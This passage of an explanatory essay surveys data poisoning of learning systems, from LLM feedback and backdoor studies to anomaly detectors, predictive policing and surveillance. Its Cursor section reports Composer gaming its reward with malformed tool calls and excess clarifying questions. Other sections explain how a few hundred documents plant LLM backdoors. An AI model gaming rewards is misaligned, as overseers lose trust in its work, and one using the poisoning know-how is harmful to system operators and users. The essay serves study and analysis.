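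A model's choice between two given statements is easier to influence than an answer it writes itself, and the ordinary user mostly failed to change the model's written answers. The training sets contained 1,000 to 5,000 examples, of which 10 to 40 per cent were poisoned. When asked open questions about the invented animals or about fake news, the model answered as it would have before. In preliminary runs with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16 per cent of the time. The paper's summary claims that a single user can "persistently alter LM knowledge and behavior", but the evidence for altered knowledge comes largely from multiple-choice questions.

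The attack worked much better on computer code. The attacker approved programs that skipped a standard security check, and the trained model then left out the check in 60 per cent of the programs it wrote in response to open requests. It is unclear how many poisoned examples this took. The revised version of the paper gives 200 out of 2,000, while the original version, which reports only the multiple-choice result for code, mentions 2,000 out of 5,000.

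Hilel and colleagues suggest that code was easier because the model could already write a program without the check and only had to become more likely to do so, whereas the animals were new to it. If they are right, the code result is more relevant to coercive systems. Software that sorts people into "threat" and "harmless" already uses both labels. Someone who wants it to overlook a particular kind of behaviour would only have to make it more likely to choose "harmless" in those cases, without teaching it a new fact.

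Hilel and colleagues also used false headlines about companies and the economy to test whether honest ratings would dilute the poison. With 2,000 ordinary examples in the training set, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the model's preference for the false headlines from about 27 to 85 per cent. With 10,000 ordinary examples, the same 1,000 raised it from 32 to 73 per cent. (The revised paper seems to give the 73 per cent figure for just 100 poisoned examples, which does not match the original.) They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Other researchers have reported the same pattern with as few as 250 planted documents.

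However, the ordinary examples in this test were unrelated to the false headlines, so they did not counteract them. In a live service, other people would also ask about the stock market and approve correct answers, and their ratings would push the model back toward those answers. Ordinary commuters' tracks would have the same effect on the station detector.

It is also unclear whether the attack works with other training methods. When the team repeated the test on the invented animals with Direct Preference Optimization, a common alternative, the poisoned choices came to 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent on free answers. The paper calls these effects "comparable", but they are far below the 51 and 65 per cent achieved with KTO. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the safeguards of commercial systems. Their experiments were also separate training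 runs, so the results do not show whether a planted preference would survive the next round of retraining on fresh ratings.

Attacks on models trained on user feedback assume that the attacker supplies the ratings. This assumption matters most for a coercive system, because a police force does not ask the people it stops whether the software was right to flag them, the way a chatbot company asks users to rate an answer. Even if it did ask, it would be unlikely to train the software on their replies.

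### Cursor's five-hour update loop

User feedback can change a model in ways its makers did not intend, even if nobody attacks it. OpenAI found this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described unusually openly how this happens in a system that updates every few hours.

The company first tried the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next change and displays it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that Tab learns from whether people accept what it suggests. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which software gives each action a numerical reward and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the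 chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when that chance is above one in four. Programmers thus label the training data simply by working. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher.

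Composer has a harder job because it carries out whole programming tasks on request. Developers usually train such models in simulation, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. But a computer is easier to simulate than the person using it. For this reason, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, published by Cursor in March 2026) describes an additional loop that trains on real users.

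Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's sessions with the current version of Composer. Software turns their reactions into rewards, which are used to adjust all of the model's weights. If automated tests show that the new version is not significantly worse, Cursor deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the method works best on data that the current version produced. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them, which probably limits how much any one user can affect an update.

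Cursor measured the gains by giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent. The improvements are modest, and the post gives no margins of error.

The same loop also taught Composer two unwanted habits. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Failed tasks earned a negative reward, but Cursor's software discarded any example with a malformed call, so a task that ended in one earned no penalty. Training therefore favoured malformed calls on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Cursor's engineers fixed this by keeping the malformed calls and counting them as failures. The invented station detector also has a filter that removes broken records, a seemingly harmless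 precaution that in Cursor's case rewarded the model for making malformed calls.

The other habit was asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. It began to respond to risky requests with a question instead of an edit. Asking is often sensible, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too much, and the rate of editing would have kept falling. Jackson and colleagues write that they caught this "through monitoring" and changed the reward. They presumably noticed it in a figure like the one in their post, which charts how often Composer edited code over time. They do not explain how they discovered the malformed calls.

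Cursor's customers were trying to get their work done, and the faults lay in rules that its own engineers had written, so this was not sabotage. But it shows how such a loop can go wrong between one set of tests and the next. The fall in editing showed up in use, so the automated tests had apparently let versions with the second habit through. At five hours per cycle, the company can release four or five versions a day, and someone who checked the figures once a week would be more than 30 versions behind. The post does not mention whether anybody approves each version before its release, so the loop may or may not count as unreviewed retraining, but staff were plainly watching what the deployed versions did.

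Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such problems more likely but also easier to notice. In a simulation, a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring just gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving, so their reactions to each exploit effectively alert developers to the flaw.

That is a good argument for a coding assistant, whose users want it to work and can tell when it doesn't. In a surveillance system, the users are guards or police officers, and the data comes from the people they watch. Officers will notice a sudden rush of false alarms, but when the software stops flagging someone, they have no alarm to check. The people it misses could report the fault, but they have every reason not to.

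## How much corrupted data it takes to change a system that keeps learning

Published estimates of how much data a poisoner needs vary widely. In one experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour in a language model trained on 260 billion tokens. In a simple mathematical model of a detector, a poisoner may need to supply more than half of the data the detector learns from. These results are compatible because everyone else in the mathematical model supplied examples that contradicted the poison, while the experiment had no such examples.

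### A detector that follows a moving average

The station detector described earlier is simple enough for exact arithmetic. Let $c$ be the centre, meaning the average of its accepted tracks, and $r$ the distance from the centre to the boundary. Each accepted track $x$ then moves the centre a little:

$$c_{\text{new}} = c + s\,(x-c)$$

The step $s$ determines how much one track counts. Suppose it is always 0.01, so the centre moves a hundredth of the way towards each accepted track. A poisoner who wants to move the centre as far as possible should put every track at the edge of the accepted region, a distance $r$ from the centre. The detector would reject a track beyond the edge, and a track closer in would move the centre less. Each poisoned track moves the centre by $0.01r$. The edge moves with it, so the next track can lie slightly further in the same direction. After 100 such tracks, the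 centre has moved by $r$.

Now suppose the detector never forgets, so that the centre is the plain average of all past tracks. If it starts with 1,000 honest tracks, the first poisoned one moves the centre by about a thousandth of $r$. By the time the poisoner has added another thousand, each new track moves it only half as far. The total shift after $i$ poisoned tracks is approximately

$$r\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{1000}\right)$$

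where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. A shift of $r$ therefore takes about 1,718 tracks, and a shift of $2r$ takes about 6,389.

Comparing 100 with 1,718 exaggerates the effect of forgetting, because a step of 0.01 corresponds to a memory of only about 100 tracks. A step of 0.001 is a fairer comparison, because it gives a new track about the same weight as in an average of 1,000 tracks.

| Shift of the centre | Fixed step of 0.01 | Fixed step of 0.001 | Average of all tracks, starting from 1,000 |
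|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 100 | 1,000 | about 1,718 |
| $2r$ | 200 | 2,000 | about 6,389 |
| $5r$ | 500 | 5,000 | about 147,400 |

For a small shift, then, the length of the detector's memory matters more than whether it forgets at all, but for a large shift, forgetting makes a huge difference. In the detector that keeps everything, the archive grows with every poisoned track, so each new one has less influence than the one before. With a fixed step, old tracks fade and the newest one always counts the same.

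Kloft and Laskov (2010) prove both results in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. The logarithmic result, for the detector that never forgets, goes back to a 2006 analysis by Nelson and Joseph, which Kloft and Laskov describe as surprisingly optimistic. They also raise the familiar objection that such a detector adapts poorly. The linear result in the table, for the detector that forgets, is their own, and they conclude that this detector "cannot be considered secure" if the attacker controls all the incoming data.

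They also tested different rules for choosing which old point to forget. Dropping a random point, or the oldest one, leaves the attacker's progress roughly linear. Dropping the old point nearest to the new one is more promising because it should preserve the variety of the data. In simulations of this rule with a memory of 100 points, the attacker's progress was still linear, and it was faster when each point had more measurements. With many measurements, the rule was even less secure than simple averaging with a fixed step.

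### How honest data limits the shift

So far, the poisoner has supplied every track. In a real station, most tracks come from commuters, and these pull the centre back.

Suppose the poisoner supplies a share $v$ of the accepted tracks, and the centre has already moved a distance $d$ from where the honest tracks average. A poisoned track pushes it forward by $s \cdot r$. An honest one pulls it back, on average, by $s \cdot d$. The further the centre has moved, the harder honest tracks pull, until the two effects cancel out at $v\,r=(1-v)\,d$. The shift therefore levels off at

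$$d_{\max}=r\,\frac{v}{1-v}$$

A poisoner who supplies 10 per cent of the accepted tracks can move the centre by at most about $0.11r$, however long the attack lasts. At 50 per cent, the limit is $r$. Kloft and Laskov derived the same formula as a limit on the expected shift and compared it with a simulation of 500,000 steps. The attacker in the simulation supplied 5 per cent of the points, for which the formula gives a limit of about $0.05r$.

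Suppose that passengers halt at the east stairs for 20 seconds on average and that $r$ is 40 seconds, so a guard comes when someone halts for a minute. If poisoners supply one track in ten, that threshold will eventually rise to about 64 seconds. In a station with 50,000 accepted tracks a day, they would have to produce 5,000 tracks every day to gain those four seconds. To raise the threshold to two minutes, they would have to supply 60 per cent of the tracks.

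Even this assumes that they know exactly where the edge is. If they go only halfway to it, they get half the shift, and if they go past it, they trigger a guard.

The step $s$ has dropped out of the formula, so in this model forgetting makes the centre move faster but not further. With a 10 per cent share and a step of 0.001, the centre covers nine-tenths of its maximum shift after about 2,560 accepted tracks, honest and poisoned together. The detector that averages everything has the same maximum shift but, starting from 1,000 tracks, needs about 11,900 accepted tracks to cover nine-tenths of it.

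The formula assumes that the detector never rejects an honest point, an assumption Kloft and Laskov call "rather artificial". At a 50 per cent share, the centre of the halting times would move from 20 seconds to 60, and the detector would accept only halts between 20 and 100 seconds. It would then flag commuters who walked straight past the stairs as unusual. If their tracks no longer entered the training set, they would stop pulling the centre back, and the poisoner could move it much faster.

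Kloft and Laskov therefore analyse a second version, in which the detector does reject honest points outside the boundary, but the operator watches the rate of false alarms. If this rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the operator reloads a safe version and pauses the learning. The maximum expected shift then becomes

$$r\,\frac{v+\alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}$$

For a 10 per cent share and a limit of one false alarm in 100 harmless tracks, this is about $0.12r$, hardly more than before. But the guarantee now depends on the operator knowing how many alarms are false. An automatic process can count alarms, but something outside the detector has to determine which are false.

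### Experiments on spam and network traffic

Researchers at Berkeley tested poisoning on more realistic systems in two early experiments. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in normal mail. They reported that an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the filter useless with the padded spam described earlier.

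The same share would move the station detector's centre by only a hundredth of $r$. The filter was much easier to damage because an email can be as long as its sender likes. One message can contain more different words than hundreds of honest messages, and change all their scores at once. A passenger can't do anything comparable because one walk through the station produces one track, which the detector discards if it is too extreme.

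A year later, in *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied a monitor for large computer networks that learned the normal pattern of traffic and raised an alarm when traffic deviated from it. In what they called a "boiling frog" attack, the attacker added a little extra traffic and increased the amount with each retraining. Each new model treated slightly more of it as normal, which made a later attack on the network more likely to go unnoticed. The passengers who halt a little longer each week at the east stairs are using the same method.

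Kloft and Laskov ran a similar test on real web traffic. They collected 2,950 harmless requests to a research institute's servers and generated 69 attacks of 20 kinds. Their detector stored 250 requests, used the nearest-point rule to choose which to discard, and raised a false alarm on about one harmless request in 1,000. For one attack of each kind, they counted the poisoned requests needed to make the detector classify that attack as normal. The detector shifted roughly in proportion to the number of poisoned requests, which matches the theoretical prediction for an attacker who controls all the new data.

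The test also showed that the best poisoned point in theory may not correspond to any request a computer could send, a difficulty the arithmetic leaves out. Kloft and Laskov used approximations instead, but these could make the requests conspicuously long. Resisters in a station would have a similar problem, because they can only produce tracks a person can walk, and the guards can see them walking.

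### Poisoning as a control problem

At the east stairs, the best strategy is always to send poisoned tracks to the edge. For most models, though, an example's effect depends on the model's current state and on the data that arrives later, so the poisoner has to plan.

Wang and Chaudhuri let their attacker alter only a limited number of examples in a stream of 400, and the attacker had to choose which ones to alter and how. They compared two aims. A semi-online attacker cares only about how the final model performs, as would people who need the cameras to fail on the day of a demonstration. A fully online attacker wants the models to perform badly all along the stream, as would people who have to walk past the cameras every day.

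The data included handwritten digits, spam and pictures of footwear, and the models were more than 90 per cent accurate without an attack. Attackers who took the order of the stream into account did more damage than those who ignored it or simply reversed labels. If only the final model counted, the most effective alterations usually came near the end of the stream when the learning rate stayed constant or fell slowly, and near the beginning when it fell quickly. Overall, the final model was the easier target.

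Poisoning did the most damage to learners with quickly falling rates, while a shrinking step gave the moving average the best protection. The results differ because the two learners start differently. The moving-average detector has 1,000 honest tracks before the poisoner arrives, so even the first poisoned track has little effect. In most of Wang and Chaudhuri's tests of fast decay, the poisoner was present from the start, and the step fell from 0.25 for the first example to about 0.0006 for the last. A shrinking step preserves whatever the model learned first, so it helps the operator only if the early data are clean.

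Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows the entire stream in advance, including data that hasn't arrived yet. Nobody in a station knows who will walk through it tomorrow. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, removed this assumption by treating poisoning as a control problem, of the kind engineers solve when they keep an aircraft or a chemical plant on course. The attacker tries to steer the model towards a chosen state while ordinary data keep pushing it elsewhere. At each step $t$, the attacker pays a cost:

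$$g_t=\lambda\,g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t)+g_{\text{per}}(z_t,a_t)$$

The first term measures how far the model $\theta_t$ is from the attacker's goal. The second measures how much the attacker changed the honest example $z_t$ to make the poisoned example $a_t$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reaching the goal matters relative to keeping the changes small. The attacker tries to minimize the weighted sum of the two terms over time, with later steps counting slightly less than earlier ones.

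A greedy attacker chooses whatever best meets its objective at the current step. A planning attacker uses past data to predict future data, plans many steps ahead, carries out only the first step, then replans. Zhang and colleagues first compared the two attackers on a learner similar to the station detector, which keeps two centres and moves them with a basic step of 0.01. Honest data pulled the centres inwards, to $-1$ and $+1$, while the attacker wanted to push them outwards, to $-3$ and $+3$.

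Over 500 steps, the attacker's score, where lower is better, was 3,643 if it did nothing and 3,372 if it was greedy. Planning reduced the score to 1,265, and an ideal attacker who knew all the future data did only slightly better, at 1,256. The planners first made large, heavily penalised changes to move the centres quickly, then small ones to hold them there. The greedy attacker never made those large early changes, so it never got near the goal.

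The pattern was similar in ten tests on real datasets. The planning attack did as well as one that knew the future data in all seven tests where the computer had time to look 80 steps ahead, and the greedy attack did only slightly better than no attack. So an attacker loses little by not knowing the future data, at least when they resemble past data. Zhang and colleagues assume that honest data always come from the same distribution. In a station where a platform might close next week, a plan based on last month's crowds would work less well.

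Their attacker also has powers that a passenger lacks. The three analyses assume the following:

| Analysis | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Kloft and Laskov | The algorithm, the training data and the current centre | Add new points, up to a fixed share in the limited version |
| Wang and Chaudhuri | The whole stream and its order, the algorithm and any defences | Alter a limited number of examples |
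| Zhang and colleagues | The update rule, the starting model and all data so far | Alter every example, at a cost |

A passenger can add tracks but can't alter other people's. Only Kloft and Laskov's attacker has the same restriction. Kloft and Laskov argue that secrecy shouldn't count as a defence, because an attacker can watch the same traffic as the detector and work out roughly what it has learned. Resisters could stand in the station and time how long people stop, but they wouldn't know which measurements the software uses or how it combines them.

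Zhang and colleagues note that their second planning method, which learns by trial and error, doesn't need the formula for the update rule. But in their experiments, the attacker could practise on 1,000 earlier examples without risking arrest.

### Attacks that a continual learner can withstand

These analyses ask how much a given attacker can achieve. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask which attacks a learner can overcome at all. In continual learning, a model trains on one batch of data after another and usually can't go back to the old batches. Hu and Duan study a large family of methods that limit how far each batch can move the model:

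$$w_t=\arg\min_{w}\left\{L_t(w)+\tfrac12\lVert w-w_{t-1}\rVert^2_{H_t}\right\}$$

The new model $w_t$ minimises the sum in the brackets. The first part, $L_t$, is the error on the new batch. The second is a penalty for moving away from the previous model $w_{t-1}$. The operator chooses the matrix $H_t$, which sets how severe the penalty is in each direction, and the attacker chooses the poison. By their standard, a defence works if the model's excess error shrinks towards zero as the number of batches grows.

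They classify attacks in three ways. An attack is frequent if it affects a constant fraction of all batches, and infrequent if it affects only a fixed number of batches, however long training lasts. It is unbounded if the amount of corruption per attack can grow at least as fast as the number of batches. It is shifted if the changes consistently push the data in one direction, rather than adding noise that averages out to zero.

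A system that keeps learning can recover from infrequent attacks, even if they are unbounded and shifted. Under Hu and Duan's assumptions, the remaining error is at most proportional to $K^2/T$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned batches and $T$ is the total number. Doubling $K$ quadruples this limit, while doubling $T$ halves it. The system can also recover from frequent attacks if they are bounded and only add noise. But no method in this family can guarantee recovery from frequent attacks that are shifted or unbounded.

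Frequent, shifted attacks look like a genuine change in the world. If people stop for longer at the east stairs every week, they might be poisoning the detector, or the station might have put up a new departure board there. A penalty strong enough to block the poisoning would also keep the detector from adapting to the new board.

Resisters who wanted to create a blind spot would be mounting this kind of attack, since they would walk through the station day after day and always shift the average in the same direction. If they did it for only one weekend, the attack would be infrequent, and later batches could erase its effect. So their persistence may matter more than how much they distort the data on any one day.

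A lack of guaranteed recovery means only that some error may remain, and that error may be too small to be much use to resisters. With the moving average, a group that supplies 10 per cent of the tracks forever keeps the centre $0.11r$ away from where it should be. The detector never recovers by Hu and Duan's standard, but in the station example the group gains only four seconds. Their impossibility result also shows only that the guarantee fails in some cases, not in every system.

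The positive results also come with conditions. Hu and Duan prove the limit of $K^2/T$ for linear regression, assuming that the true relation between inputs and answers never changes and that the attacker corrupts only the labels. The first assumption fails for a coercive system whenever people's habits change. The second may fail too, because the system's targets may control their behaviour, which is the input, but not the labels.

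Hu and Duan also tested image classifiers on a sequence of 100 batches and poisoned ten of them at random with a shifted attack. The attack slowed learning for two standard methods, but the one that mixed stored clean pictures into each new batch was harmed less than the one that used only the penalty. Honest data limited the damage, as it did with the moving average, although here the operator had stored it.

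### What 250 documents did

All of this suggests that a poisoner needs a substantial share of the data, but the best-known recent result seems to show the opposite. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the poisoned share of the data hardly mattered for the language models they tested. About 250 documents were enough to poison a model of any size they tried.

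The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then gibberish. A model that had learned the pattern would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it. They trained 72 models in total, repeating each combination three times to reduce the risk of chance results.

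They measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, which rises sharply when a model writes gibberish. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's, a share more than 20 times as large, yet they had much the same effect on both.

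In a second set of experiments, the trigger instead made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. The same was true when the team fine-tuned finished chatbots, or trained them further on a smaller set of examples. In these tests, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required.

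Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. But the trigger's rarity probably matters too. Hardly any other documents contained it, so the other 260 billion tokens gave the model almost no evidence about what should follow it. Hardt and colleagues also make rarity a condition for collective action by small groups. At the east stairs, by contrast, every commuter who halts for 20 seconds adds data that works against the poisoning.

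As a rule of thumb, then, the share of training data that is poisoned matters when honest data cover the same thing as the poison. When only the poisoner's data cover it, the number of poisoned examples matters instead, and the rest of the training set offers little protection.

The 250 documents did not make the models write any worse when the trigger was absent. This was by design, since the attacker wanted the backdoor to stay hidden. Someone who wanted to make a whole system useless would have to change its behaviour on ordinary inputs, where honest data are plentiful. Souly and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

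Not every model can learn an exception. The station detector stores one average, so it cannot record that a certain rare sign means "ignore this person", and it may not measure that sign at all. Large neural networks can store such rules, and a coercive system built on one could in principle acquire a backdoor from a small number of examples. But the attackers in these experiments wrote the whole document, both the trigger and the response to it. To do the same to a system that sorts people into "threat" and "harmless", attackers would have to supply the label as well as the behaviour.

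The team trained models from scratch no larger than 13 billion parameters and planted only simple behaviours. They say more complex behaviours might need more data. Their threshold of 250 is specific to the gibberish attack, and they give no reason to expect the same number for a face-recognition model or a crime-prediction tool.

A planted behaviour also has to survive later training, which matters most in a system that keeps learning. When Souly and colleagues kept training the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

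Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied a related question with models of up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor planted in one stage of a chatbot's training almost never worked after a clean next stage, but it came back when they poisoned that stage too. In one version of the training, poisoning both stages succeeded even though poisoning either one alone achieved little. They conclude that clean training deactivates a backdoor without removing it.

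Their stages were different kinds of training, each done once, so the result may not apply to a system that repeats the same update every day. If it does, resisters who corrupted one update and then stopped would probably lose most of what they gained. Those who could still get data into later updates might regain it with less poison than they needed the first time.

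## Whose data and labels coercive systems learn from

In the experiments where 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, the attackers wrote both the inputs and the answers paired with them. The people a coercive system targets can rarely control both. They can change how they write or move, but a censor, a police officer or the software itself usually labels that behavior as a threat or not.

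Poisoning can backfire when guards label the data. Suppose guards in the invented station label people's halts at the east stairs, and the detector learns what share of them were "unusual". Among 1,000 halts by commuters, the guards marked 50, or 5 per cent. Resisters then add 100 halts to make halting look normal. If the guards mark none of these, the share falls only to about 4.5 per cent. If the guards find the new crowd suspicious and mark 80, the share rises to about 12 per cent, and the detector will flag more of the people who halt there.

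Control over data and labels differs a good deal between kinds of system:

| System | Data | Who decides the label | What targets can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship filter | Posts and messages | Censors, perhaps also users who flag posts | What they write, and where |
| Predictive policing | Crime records | Police officers, and residents who report crimes | Whether they report a crime |
| Face recognition | Photographs and camera footage | Whoever matches names to faces, often a state registry | The photographs they post |
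| Military target selection | Phones and addresses, among other things | Not publicly known | Some of their habits |

### Censorship filters

A censorship filter learns from posts that people have already labelled acceptable or forbidden. The Hong Kong activist and former legislator Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes how WeChat, Weibo and Douyin adopted automated filters when there were too many posts for human reviewers to check. Software now scans posts first, and people still make the final judgement, particularly in ambiguous cases. Their decisions could serve as new labels, but there is little public information about which platforms retrain on them, or how often.

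Outsiders can easily misjudge which posts censors will remove. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Criticism of the government often survived, while collective expression did not. A resister who assumed that the censors labelled all criticism as forbidden would have been wrong. The censors' criteria may have changed since 2013.

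Ordinary users may also supply some labels by flagging other people's posts, if platforms train on those flags. This would give the public some influence over what a filter learns. In a study by Tony Zirui Yang, summarised by PoliSciData, more than half of the respondents said they had flagged content. Those who had were more likely to support the censorship, and an experiment found that encouraging people to flag simulated posts increased their support. Opponents who tried to influence a filter by flagging posts would therefore compete with many supporters of the censorship.

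Censors have also started to use large language models, according to *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI. Such a model gets most of its knowledge from general text before anybody trains it to censor, so it matters who wrote that text. The Chinese state has a great deal of influence over text in Chinese. Eddie Yang, who named the authoritarian data problem, points out that the government-backed encyclopedia Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, while the Chinese Wikipedia, which China bans, has 1.3 million. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers writing in *Nature* found state-controlled Chinese content in the training data of language models, although the evidence does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies' models.

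### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to recommend where officers should patrol. The officers record the crimes they find, and these records help determine the next recommendation. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the long-term effects of this loop.

In the simplest model, one officer covers two areas. Each day, the software randomly picks an area to send the officer to, with probability proportional to the area's recorded crimes. If area A has 60 records and area B has 40, the officer has a 60 per cent chance of being sent to A. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds a record for that area, but it adds none for the other area because nobody was there to look.

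When crime is equally common in both areas, the software never learns this. The split of patrols eventually settles at a fixed ratio that depends on chance and on the starting records. In Oakland, California, the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379 incidents. If the software had started from those records and crime had been equal from then on, about 62 per cent of patrols would have continued to go to the first neighbourhood indefinitely.

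When the crime rates differ, the feedback loop exaggerates the difference. Suppose an officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 per cent chance in B. On average, each visit to B adds slightly more to the record than a visit to A, so B gets more visits, which produce still more records. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B, although dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send only about 52 per cent of them there.

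With rates this close, however, the long-run outcome takes a very long time to appear. If both areas start with the same number of records and we leave chance aside, B has only about twice as many as A by the time A's have grown a thousandfold. Discarding records over time speeds this up, because the total stops growing and new records don't lose influence. In the Oakland simulations, the rates were further apart and each record had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after every round. Within 1,000 days, nearly all patrols were going to the first neighbourhood, although the estimated rates of drug use would have justified sending only 56.7 per cent there.

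In this version, residents have no say in the data, except by hiding a crime from an officer who is already there. They gain some influence if the software also uses crimes that the public reports, because reports come in from both areas wherever the officer happens to be. Rearranged, the equation that Ensign and colleagues give for the long-run share of patrols in area A, $x$, is

$$x=\frac{w_d\,d_A\,x+w_r\,r_A}{w_d\,\big(d_A\,x+d_B\,(1-x)\big)+w_r\,(r_A+r_B)}$$

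The numerator counts new records from A, and the denominator counts all new records. A visiting officer discovers crimes at rates $d_A$ and $d_B$, residents report them at rates $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the software weights the two kinds of record by $w_d$ and $w_r$. Only the number of discovered crimes depends on $x$, so only those crimes contribute to the feedback loop.

Giving reports even a little weight greatly reduces the error. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, B eventually gets every patrol if the software ignores reports, about 62 per cent of patrols if reports have a tenth of the weight, and about 54 per cent if they have half. Ensign and colleagues stress that some error always remains.

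The equation also implies that residents can have a lot of influence. If officers discover crimes at the same rate in both areas, their discoveries only reproduce the existing split of patrols, and residents' reports alone determine where it settles, even if the reports have very little weight. In that case, if people in A are afraid of the police and report half as many crimes as people in B, A will eventually get only a third of the patrols. This can happen without anyone intending it, and people who don't report crimes also go without help when they need it.

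Residents' influence depends on which records a police department uses. Burglary victims usually call the police, but drug buyers do not report the sale, so a system trained on drug arrests would learn almost entirely from officers' own choices.

The operator can correct for where it sends patrols without knowing the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police visit an area. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the software drops 90 per cent of the crimes discovered there and 10 per cent of those discovered in B. In their simulations of PredPol, a commercial product that several US police departments used, this brought the average forecast close to the true rates. But the method wouldn't correct for reports distorted by residents' fear, because it assumes that reports follow actual crime. Ensign and colleagues admit that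 considerable evidence contradicts that assumption.

### Face and movement surveillance

In a face-recognition system, the label is a name, and the state often has both the face and the name on file. Sfera, the Moscow metro's payment system, draws on passport databases and records from public services and local administration, according to Sania and colleagues. Its developers trained its models partly on data extracted from a doxxing app, which exposes people's private details. Muscovites had little say in this. Altering photographs before posting them doesn't change the passport photographs the state has on file.

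Repression may even improve this kind of data. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) describes research by the economist David Yang, who was not involved in the censorship studies discussed here. He and his colleagues argue that Chinese face-recognition firms benefit from the huge amounts of surveillance data the state gives them. Fear does not make it harder for a camera to get a usable picture of someone.

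The cameras also seem to work as the government intends. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao, David Yang and colleagues, compared government purchases of face-recognition technology across China with records of unrest. Local unrest led to more purchases, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The study shows that a government can benefit from AI in a country where people censor themselves, but not that the software was accurate, since cameras can also deter people who merely believe they work.

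Systems that track movement or assess suspicion need a different label, because no registry lists who is a threat. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang combines biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data with records of second-hand cars. Officials can also enter reports that a resident has donated to a mosque or preached without permission. The police reportedly use simple rules to decide whom to detain, so these reports may never train a model, but they can still lead to someone being sent to a camp. The platform's cameras also feed several "Uyghur detection" algorithms. These must have learned from faces labelled by ethnicity, but little is public about who labelled them or which pictures they used.

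### Military target selection

Least is known about the labels in military systems. The Israeli army's Unit 8200 developed Lavender to identify militants in Gaza. According to reports that Sania and colleagues cite, it was more likely to select people who changed phones and addresses every few months. In a war, many people do both because they have lost their phones or homes. Their efforts to stay alive therefore made them look more like targets, the opposite of what a resister would want.

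The public record does not establish who labelled Lavender's training examples, or whether anyone retrained it during the war. Analysts' approvals would have made poor labels, because the analysts reportedly checked little beyond whether the person was male. A model retrained on them would mostly have learned to reproduce its predecessor's outputs. The targets could not see these decisions and had little chance to correct them. Lavender may no longer be in use, but Sania and colleagues found no confirmation.

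### Officials who distort their own reports

The people with the most control over labels usually work for the operator. A resister might produce a few unusual records, while a local official may decide how to classify everything that happens in a district.

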